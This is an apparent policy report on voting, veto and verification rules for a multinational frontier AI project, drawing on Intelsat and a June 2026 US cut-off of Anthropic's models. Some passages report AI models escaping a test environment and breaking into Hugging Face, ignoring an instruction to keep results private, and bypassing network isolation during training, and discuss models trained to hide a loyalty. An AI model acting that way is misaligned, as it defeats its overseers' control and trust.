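# Verification and Veto Mechanisms in Multilateral AI Development Agreements

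## Shared AI projects and the power of their largest member

Verification and veto mechanisms are the inspections, voting rules and technical locks that the parties to an international AI agreement use to hold one another to its terms. They matter most in a joint project, where several governments own and oversee an AI development programme under one agreement. Building the most capable AI systems takes so much money, electricity and hardware that the partners would contribute very unequally. One state, the dominant member, would hold the largest share of the votes, money, chips or sites. In any project that includes the United States, the dominant member is almost certainly the United States, and its partners have to work out how to bind a government that owns most of what the agreement covers.

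### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

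The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and they found the flaws too. The company nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department had imposed the controls by private letter, and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. In the same weeks,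 OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it first to partners the administration had approved.

No agreement gave America's allies a say in the shutdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

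Unlike these countries, which were customers of a private company, partners in a joint project could invoke a treaty, but that may not help them much. The US government acted through its legal power over a company on its own territory, and it would have the same power over a joint project's data centre in Texas and the foreign engineers who work there.

### Weights, compute and FLOP

A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights. The chips pass examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Compute means the AI chips and the calculations they carry out to train and run models.

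The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. It suits a treaty because an inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put it at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size above which one of the proposals below would require permission, and suppose that somebody has 100,000 H100s working at full speed:

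10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or about 117 days.

Real runs get perhaps half the theoretical speed, so eight months is nearer the mark.

The same sum gives a feel for American dominance. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, reproduce counts by the research group Epoch AI for October 2025: the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries between them. At full speed the American chips would finish that run in 11 days. The six allies would need 148. (Nobody could yoke every chip in a country to a single run, and the counts are a year old; the comparison is only about scale.)

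### Finding out and refusing

Verification gives members information about whether another member is keeping the agreement, while a veto lets one member stop a decision by refusing consent. In June 2026, Britain had information but no veto. Anthropic noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but British users lost the model at the same moment as everyone else.

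Much of the recent diplomacy on AI would leave a country in that position. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a call from Paris for independent assessments of models and better reporting of incidents. The French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A government that learned something alarming from these assessments or reports could publish it or complain.

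A veto without verification fails differently. Suppose that all members must agree before anyone releases the weights, but there are no inspectors. The dominant member's technicians could copy the file without a vote, and the other members would still believe that they could block its release.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement gives the same inspectors the power to verify and to veto. American and Chinese inspectors work inside the training facility, check the code, and must both approve in writing before a run above 10²² FLOP can start. Even so, a state could expel the inspectors and start the run openly. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching hidden breaches do not prevent open ones; for those they rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting the offender's AI work. Designers of joint projects have tried to solve this problem by making the partners'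 consent physically necessary, for instance by splitting the key to the weights so that no single state holds all of it.

### Four designs

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out an unusually concrete plan for a joint project that includes the United States. The project's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI" after its model, Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built a shared satellite network from the 1960s.

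MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan could join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the odds that China takes part. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the rest. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (a condition that the attached draft treaty leaves out). Half of the compute would be in the United States. Members would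 need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the building. To guard against an American takeover, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and a kill switch that could shut down data centres from outside.

MacAskill thinks the United States might sign partly because its partners would bring money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and partly because they could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make chips. The June cut-off suggests another reason. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might raise American leverage for a while and then drive allies to reduce their dependence on American AI. But MacAskill's case also relies on the United States still controlling most of what happens. Each power the plan leaves with the United States makes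 the plan easier for it to accept but less useful to everyone else. MacAskill is tentative about the whole proposal and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

A partnership without either superpower avoids that bargain. Adrien Abecassis and colleagues (not David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft) discuss what they call bridge powers, countries with real AI talent, data and chips, but too little of them to stay at the frontier alone. These countries can buy American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or hold back from using them and grow weak. The memo listed a full cut-off of service among the dangers of dependence seven months before one happened. It proposes that bridge powers pool their resources. The talent exists, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Raising the money is harder.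 The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, and a developer needs several runs for each generation of models.

The memo says little about governance. It recommends quick decisions, advises against long consensus procedures and leaves the voting rule to the founders. One founder would still be the largest member, though probably by a much smaller margin than if the United States joined. The United States would also remain part of the supply chain, since the chips would in practice still be American designs. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in early 2026, argues similarly for a club that the EU would start with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

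Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would restrict AI development rather than share it. They think that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe, and that one built with present methods could wipe out humanity. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used for its R1 model. Any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the training limit. The governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agree. Each could therefore block the other, and most other states would have no vote on the council. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, even a joint project with perfect voting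 rules would be a mistake, because its members would be unable to control the AI they built.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving development to companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy, including foreign governments. Legal barriers would be meant to make it as difficult and costly as possible for the host state to seize these companies. The host government could still block unsafe products, so foreign shareholders would own part of a company that remained subject to the host's law.

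### What a dominant member could do alone

Six acts recur in these proposals or follow from them.

- Seizing the data centres. MacAskill's fear is about timing: the United States lets the project run until it has produced AGI, then takes full control of the buildings.
- Copying the weights. A copy leaves the original where it was, so the partners may notice nothing, and the state that has it can run the model on chips outside the project.
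- Training in secret. The 100,000 H100s in the sum above are about 9% of the American chips that Epoch AI counted in October 2025. A government would have to hide that share of its stock for eight months or so.
- Building in loyalty to one state. Developers could train the model to favour a single government, and to conceal the preference until it mattered. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of AI models as effectively opaque, so inspectors could have the whole file in front of them and miss it. MacAskill would have the members agree on rules for the model's behaviour that forbid loyalty to any one country or person.
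- Deploying without consent, which means putting a model to work, in an army or on the market, before the partners have agreed. A sale is public. Use inside an intelligence service might stay hidden for years.
- Cutting members off. The June order was the complete version. Abecassis and colleagues also mention degraded service and the quiet withholding of the best capabilities, which a victim would find harder to prove.

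Inspectors add little protection against a seizure or an open cut-off by the dominant member, since everyone would see it happen. To protect themselves in those cases, the partners need to hold something that the dominant member cannot do without. A vote doesn't help against copying, secret training or hidden loyalty until somebody has found the breach.

### The position in December 2026

No joint frontier AI project is publicly known as of early December 2026. Bostrom observed in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier effort and that no national government did so openly. This still appears to be true of international organisations.

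Existing shared AI projects are either led by companies or narrow. On 3 December the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight European groups, including the AI developer Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML, would work together on AI projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) lists computing capacity for "cutting-edge AI models" among the plans. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited American and Chinese restrictions on access to technology as a reason to invest. But the companies would do the building, and nothing in the announcement resembles a treaty with votes.

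CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments own together, is closer in legal form. In October it agreed with Mistral to develop a model called Flare. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reported that the model will learn from simulated particle collisions and take over some of the work of identifying particles. The agreement is a statement of intent, with no published budget or timetable.

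Governments cooperate on testing AI and supplying the chips for it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a ten-member network, including the United States and the EU, that exchanges methods for evaluating advanced models. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply and manufacturing, includes Japan, South Korea, the UK, Israel and, since February, India. Nolan calls it an attempt to lock allies into American infrastructure. Neither group builds models, and Abecassis and colleagues found no direct precedent for multinational frontier development. They considered CERN, whose members contribute proportionally and govern together, the nearest framework to adapt.

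## Choosing which decisions need other members' consent

The founders of a joint project have to choose which decisions need other members' consent before they negotiate what majority is required. A project that asked nine governments to approve every purchase would progress very slowly, and the United States would have little reason to join it. If too few decisions need consent, the dominant member can do most of what its partners fear without breaking a rule.

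### Four tests

Members can decide which acts need consent mostly by asking whether they can undo the act, how fast someone must take it, whether the other members can see it happen, and whether it shifts power between members.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for an AGI programme run by the US government alone, suggests simple majorities for low-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones that may be irreversible. Releasing model weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material, still circulates widely despite its withdrawal. Many other acts are only partly reversible. An operator can switch a model off, for example, but can't undo what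 it has already done.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a vote. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Nine governments could not hold a vote in that hour, so they would have to agree beforehand on who may act.

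Whether the other members can see an act depends largely on where it happens. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a model on the market attracts user reports, research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, none of which exist for a model used only inside its developer. If a treaty requires consent for something the other members cannot see, it also has to require reports or inspections, because otherwise they will vote only on what the dominant member chooses to bring them.

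The fourth test has little to do with safety. A model could behave perfectly and still leave eight members worse off if only the ninth member's intelligence service could use it. Technical experts can't settle that kind of question for governments.

### MacAskill's list of major decisions

The draft treaty in MacAskill's Forethought plan sets nine kinds of decision apart as major:

- which company to hire to develop AGI;
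- what limits to put on the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave;
- when to deploy a model;
- whether to pass intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to private companies;
- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to exclude a would-be member that is willing to invest and follow the rules;
- whether a non-member is in good standing, which depends on its keeping to the project's limit on training and not attacking members;
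- amendments to the treaty;
- enforcement of the project's agreements.

These decisions need a supermajority, as important decisions did in Intelsat. So does the project's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties safety precautions to a model's capabilities. Everything else needs only a simple majority, which leaves the day-to-day running to the United States. MacAskill argues that this makes American participation more feasible and decisions quicker. Forethought argues in its introduction to the series that the partners can get most of the benefit of an international project by influencing "only a relatively small number of decisions".

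Most of the decisions on the list pass the tests well. Nobody can recall released weights, and a hidden loyalty in the constitution would be hard to see and would shift a lot of power. Enforcement decisions fit them badly. A supermajority rule restrains a dominant member that wants to act, but it also protects that member when its partners want to act against it, because a member with 52% of the votes can block a two-thirds majority.

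### Gaps in the list

"Deploy" is the least precise word in it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, found that in most cases the term could cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. A dominant member in a hurry would prefer the narrow reading, which excludes internal use.

If "deployment" meant only release to the public, neither of the unreleased models involved in two incidents at OpenAI would have needed a vote. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how models without guardrails, including one that OpenAI had not released, escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Another unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them online. OpenAI withdrew that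 model from internal use and later restored it with better safeguards.

Adding the words "internal use" would help only if the treaty defined them. California's AI safety law, SB 53, asks developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law leaves "extensively" undefined. Their definition of internal deployment covers systems available only within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by task: AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure. The task-based definition suits a joint project better because, under Kwon and Casper's, the dominant member could sell some version of a model to the public and argue that the clause no longer applied to that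 model.

Another decision that may need consent is who gets a model once the members have agreed to deploy it. In June 2026 the US government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", in the words of an OpenAI memo quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). MacAskill's list covers when to deploy, but if choosing the customers counted as day-to-day running, the United States could win the vote on deployment and then serve its own agencies first.

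The list of major decisions also omits approving members' own training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and changing that limit, both of which the project could do. Read literally, the treaty would let the United States use its own votes to approve its own national run or raise the limit. This looks like an oversight, and adding both decisions to the list would fix it.

The use of AI systems to direct research is the hardest gap to close because it has no launch date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a November 2026 study by METR, an independent research organisation. METR found that people still controlled research at Anthropic, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. OpenAI has written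 that any move to fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Under MacAskill's voting rule, one democracy could decide on such a move for all nine founders.

Members can't vote on a gradual change as it happens, so they would need to agree on a measurable limit in advance. They could base it on disclosures that Charnock and colleagues suggest: how long models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard cap on how much AI may speed up research, since a thirtyfold acceleration could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review.

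MacAskill's scaling policy could close several of these gaps, because a supermajority has to approve it. But the draft doesn't specify what the policy would contain, and a simple majority would presumably interpret it from day to day.

### Consent to start and consent to stop

Suppose that a training run needs two thirds of the votes, and that the United States holds 52% and its partners 48%. If the partners distrust the plan, they can block it. Now suppose that they agree, and a month after the run begins they see something alarming. If a halt also needs two thirds, their 48% is not enough to stop the run, so they lose their veto over the run once they agree to start it.

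One remedy is for members to approve the run only up to a fixed point, where it stops unless they approve the next stage. Another is to let a few members, or even a single official, halt it without a vote. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly separates fast and slow powers. Its council acts only by consensus, but a technical body can act quickly unless a council member vetoes it. Some of the technical body's changes lapse unless the council later approves them.

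OpenAI's practice shows how much the two speeds can differ. In September 2026, a model in training bypassed the company's network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that halts model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

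Members could also abuse a power to halt training. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for some decisions, including resuming training after a pause. If a small group of members can both order a halt and block the restart, it has a veto over the whole project, which it can use to bargain over money or contracts. This is a reason to keep emergency pauses short unless more members confirm them.

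The agreement also needs to define "stop." The American stop order of June 2026 was aimed only at foreign nationals. A stop should therefore apply to the model everywhere, including in the state that orders it. Cutting off one member while the others keep the model is a different act and should require the others' consent.

### Checkpoints, reports and a board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of how such consent might work, although for a single country. The project's technical teams would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint:

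1. before pre-training, the long first phase of a training run;
2. after pre-training and before post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks and adds safety features;
3. before internal deployment, which the board could approve for some purposes and refuse for others;
4. before each grant of further access to systems, data or computing power.

At each decision point, the project team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A separate team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome. A board of technical experts would then vote, and the model could advance only with a supermajority. The closest analogy is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions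 binding on the project's managers.

Between checkpoints, the board would receive a report at regular intervals (every quarter, say), after a set increase in effective compute, and whenever a capability on an agreed list appeared. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Under those rules, the board would receive six, three and two reports respectively on the way to a model with 100 times its predecessor's effective compute. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that the board has time to think.

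Diplomats have not yet agreed on numerical thresholds. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Their statement did not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

OpenAI now runs a company version of these checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model as an agent. So a consent point for internal use is practical, at least when the developer itself gives the consent.

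Members of a joint project would have to vote often. METR's study found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At four votes per model, that pace would require 12 votes in about four months, or one every ten days.

The board's remit also excludes much of what partner governments would care about. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to the wider policy establishment, while admitting that the line between them is blurred. In a joint project, member states would need to vote on questions of power, perhaps after a technical board had approved the safety case. The standard for safety cases may also be too high to meet. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A member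 that wanted the project to fail could stall it by insisting that the rules be followed.

### Can members veto acts and leave knowledge alone?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that vetoes work at decision points and need not restrict knowledge. Nuclear non-proliferation limits uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium chemistry. Research ethics boards can refuse a particular study on human subjects without forbidding the research question, and export controls restrict transfers rather than publication. Sahoo and colleagues credit the nuclear regime with partial success because nine states have nuclear weapons, compared with predictions of 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s.

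If Sahoo and colleagues are right, partners can share research freely and vote only on a handful of acts. But they don't keep to this principle. They suggest delaying some publications until someone has assessed the risk, and making grants conditional on a committee's review before publication.

The nuclear comparison also depends on enrichment staying difficult even for people who understand it. In AI, by contrast, a better method reduces the hardware a developer needs. If a discovery cuts the compute for a given model tenfold, a run that used to take 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10²⁶ and falls below MacAskill's limit. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence in METR's study partly for this reason. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

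Vetoes over specific actions work for model weights, large training runs and deployment, because someone has to copy a file or occupy a data centre. They work poorly for methods, because the dominant member's engineers would remember them when they went home. The other members could insist on learning those methods at the same time as everyone else, and on lowering the compute limit as methods improve.

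### Six decisions, sorted

| Decision | Can members undo it? | How fast? | Can others see it? | Does it shift power? | Consent it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | No | Can wait | Yes | Yes, partly to outsiders | Supermajority beforehand; silence counts as refusal |
| Start a very large training run | Mostly, at a cost in time and money | Can wait | Partly | Yes, if one member controls the result | Supermajority beforehand, expiring at the next checkpoint |
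| Use a new model internally for AI research | The model, yes; its effects, perhaps not | Days | No | Yes | Supermajority for each named purpose, with regular reports |
| Let AI systems direct research | Harder with each new model | Gradual | No | Yes | A measured limit agreed in advance; a new vote to exceed it |
| Halt a run after an alarm | Yes | Minutes | Yes, if staff must report it | Little, if the halt is brief and applies to all | None to stop; a vote to resume |
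| Adopt a new safety test | Yes | Weeks | Yes, if members receive the results | Little | Simple majority |

Founders are likely to disagree most about the third row. A model that speeds up research is most valuable in its first weeks, so the dominant member will want to use it at once, and its partners will have no independent way of knowing that it has. Approval by purpose offers a compromise, since the members could allow safety testing on the first day and withhold permission to design the next model until they had seen the test results.

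## Setting vote shares and majorities

Once the founders have agreed which decisions need consent, they have to settle how many votes each member gets and how many votes a decision needs. They should set these two numbers together, because a member with 52% of the votes can pass any decision alone under a simple majority rule but can only block decisions under a two-thirds rule.

### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

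If a decision needs k votes out of n, then n − k + 1 votes can block it, because their refusal leaves only k − 1. If nine founders have one vote each and a decision needs six, four founders can block it (9 − 6 + 1). If it needs eight, two can block it, and under unanimity any one can. The same formula applies to the holders of a split key or to signatures on the rules built into AI chips.

The same logic applies to weighted votes. If a decision needs at least q% of the votes, any group with more than (100 − q)% can stop it. Blocking a decision therefore takes just over a third of the votes under a two-thirds rule and just over 15% under an 85% rule.

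Under a two-thirds rule, a member with 52% of the votes needs another 14.7 percentage points from its partners to pass a proposal, but it can block any proposal alone. The partners hold the other 48 points and need more than 33.3 of them, or about seven tenths, to block a proposal. Raising the threshold further makes it easier for the partners to block, but does not remove the dominant member's veto. To remove it, the members have to cap that member's votes or let a large enough number of the others override its veto.

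### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As the number of people who must agree rises, a decision takes more time and bargaining, but the expected harm from losing a vote falls. That harm reaches zero under unanimity, because a member can refuse anything that would hurt it. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of decision-making and expected harm. A group should therefore use different rules for different decisions, with a low threshold where a bad outcome does little harm and a high one where it could be ruinous.

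Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to states and conclude that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory in some way. They blame the difficulty of the problem more than the behaviour of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member buys votes on each issue and pays the square of the number it buys. Suppose each founder in MacAskill's plan had a budget equal to its percentage share of the equity and spent all of it on one decision. The United States would spend 52 and get 7.2 votes. If its eight partners split their 15% equally, each would get about 1.4 votes, or 11 in total, and they would outvote the United States even though it had paid in more than three times as much as all of them together. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. The United States would surely refuse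 to fund most of a project on those terms.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that organisations that handle security tend towards unanimity, while those that handle large sums of money tend to weight votes by contribution. The survey is informal and relies partly on conversations with language models. A joint AI project would be both expensive and a security matter, so there is a case for either rule. The survey's example of what can go wrong without weighted votes is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Its members would not accept weighted voting, and the United States stayed out.

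### Intelsat's rules of 1964

MacAskill took much of his plan from Intelsat, so its voting rules are relevant here. In 1964 the United States was the only country that had built and launched communications satellites. It could have set up a worldwide system alone, but it wanted partners, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In a position paper that February, reproduced in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the United States recognised that its bargaining power might be at its peak in the system's first years. COMSAT, the American company that would run the satellites, wanted to deal with the European governments one at a time, but they replied that they were determined to negotiate together. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia in the talks as a counterweight, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for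 International AGI Governance* (2025).

Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The first figure appears to have two digits swapped. The annex to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0%, and the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only with that number. Later members could receive at most 17% in total, and the original members' quotas would shrink proportionally to make room. The American minimum was therefore 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%. If the United States had started with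 60.1%, its share could have fallen to 49.9%, and it would have lost its majority.

The other members held 39 points. The European countries had 30.5 of these, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5.

The governing committee was supposed to aim for unanimity. If it failed, an ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. But a quorum required the largest member's votes plus at least 8.5 points from others, so the United States could not hold a meeting alone. The European countries could not prevent a meeting by staying away, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly enough votes to make up the quorum.

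Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a majority. They included:

- the type of satellite;
- budgets, large contracts and launches;
- the charge for using the system, and calls for extra money;
- the quotas of new members and the terms on which they joined;
- amendments and rules of procedure;
- COMSAT's pay as manager.

To pass one of these, the committee needed members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. The United States was the largest, with 61 points, so the threshold was 73.5. The other members had only 39 points together and could not pass anything without it. The United States needed at least one European vote, because its three non-European partners had only 8.5 points between them. Europe could block a decision only if it was nearly united. Opponents had to withhold more than 26.5 points, and Britain, France and West Germany together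 had just 20.6. They would have needed the next four largest European members too.

For a few decisions, the required margin dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. These were the choice of satellite type for the first global system, and particular budget items, contracts and launches for the first satellites and that global system. After 60 days, support from Canada, Australia and Japan was enough, so a united Europe could no longer stop the United States from going ahead. Later improvements to the system always needed the full 12.5 points.

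New members weakened Europe's position further, because the United States could seek support from each non-European country that joined. Once these countries held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could collect 12.5 points without any European member. By late 1968 Intelsat had 63 members. Admission terms were among the fourteen decisions, so the European governments could have protected themselves, but they would have had to act early.

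It is hard to tell how much these voting rules mattered day to day, because Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously. Unanimous decisions are common in international organisations. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 such organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Even without a vote, members usually know how one would end, which affects how long they hold out.

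### How the United States gave up its veto

The Europeans had accepted the temporary 1964 rules in exchange for a promise of new negotiations, which they expected to enter from a stronger position. In October 1968 they said that no single country, and no combination of the two or three largest, should be able to impose or block a decision.

Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), an internal American position paper, describes how American officials approached the question of their veto. The United States had proposed a two-thirds majority for important decisions, which would have preserved its veto because it expected to hold more than a third of the votes for at least three to five years. By November its officials thought they could not get a permanent veto, and they discussed what to ask for in return for giving it up. Instead of a cut in American votes, they preferred a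 rule that no one or two members could block a decision, because the United States would keep its full weight when it wanted to pass something. They also thought the United States would give up little under this rule, since it could almost certainly always find two or more members unwilling to overrule it on an important matter.

In the end it accepted both. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and appears in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

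1. at least four governors voted for it and held two thirds of the votes;
2. all the governors except at most three voted for it, however few votes they held.

The United States alone could still block the first route, because the others held only 60% of the vote. But on a board of 20 governors, 17 could overrule it by the second route, so it needed three allies to stop them. This closely matches the European demand, since three members could neither impose a decision nor prevent one.

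Partners in a joint AI project may not get the same chance to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, which members would have to replace no later than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. The temporary voting rules could therefore cover every decision about how to build AGI and who may use it first. Both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If the American lead in AI grew instead, the partners would enter the second negotiation with less bargaining power than they had in the first. They should therefore assume that the first set of rules will matter most.

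### Large members without a majority

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes mainly by the size of each member's economy. Some decisions need 70% of the votes. Amendments and changes to the quotas need 85%, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block these alone, according to Forethought's survey. The United States must therefore hold more than 15% of the votes, though far too few to pass anything on its own. It can keep its veto indefinitely because taking votes away from it would require a change of quotas, which it can block.

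An 85% rule would give the partners in MacAskill's plan much less blocking power. The eight smaller founders would together own exactly 15% of the equity. If all the equity carried votes, they could not block a decision even if they all voted no, because the remaining 85% would be just enough to pass it.

ITER, the fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, comes closer to a joint AI project because its members are building something together. The EU has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, so even the EU needs at least one partner to form a majority. Many of the most important decisions require unanimity, including those on the budget, the choice of director-general, cost sharing, new members and amendments. A project can therefore give a large contributor a big share of the votes and still give every member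 a veto. But requiring unanimity on the budget would be dangerous in a race to build AI, because one member could hold up the project until it got what it wanted on some other issue.

A double majority is a middle course that requires both a share of the members and a share of the votes or population. In the Council of the EU, a qualified majority needs at least 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, can amend its rules only with the support of three fifths of its members, holding four fifths of the votes. Requiring both shares stops a few large members from deciding everything and many small members from spending the large members' money.

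### Two thirds of which votes?

The draft treaty in MacAskill's plan for Forethought requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, while the plan's main text also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The plan allocates votes by equity, except that companies get no votes. The later investors who can buy the last 23% of the equity may include companies, so the American share of the votes depends on who buys it. It also depends on whether the 10% set aside for countries in good standing carries votes, which the plan leaves unclear.

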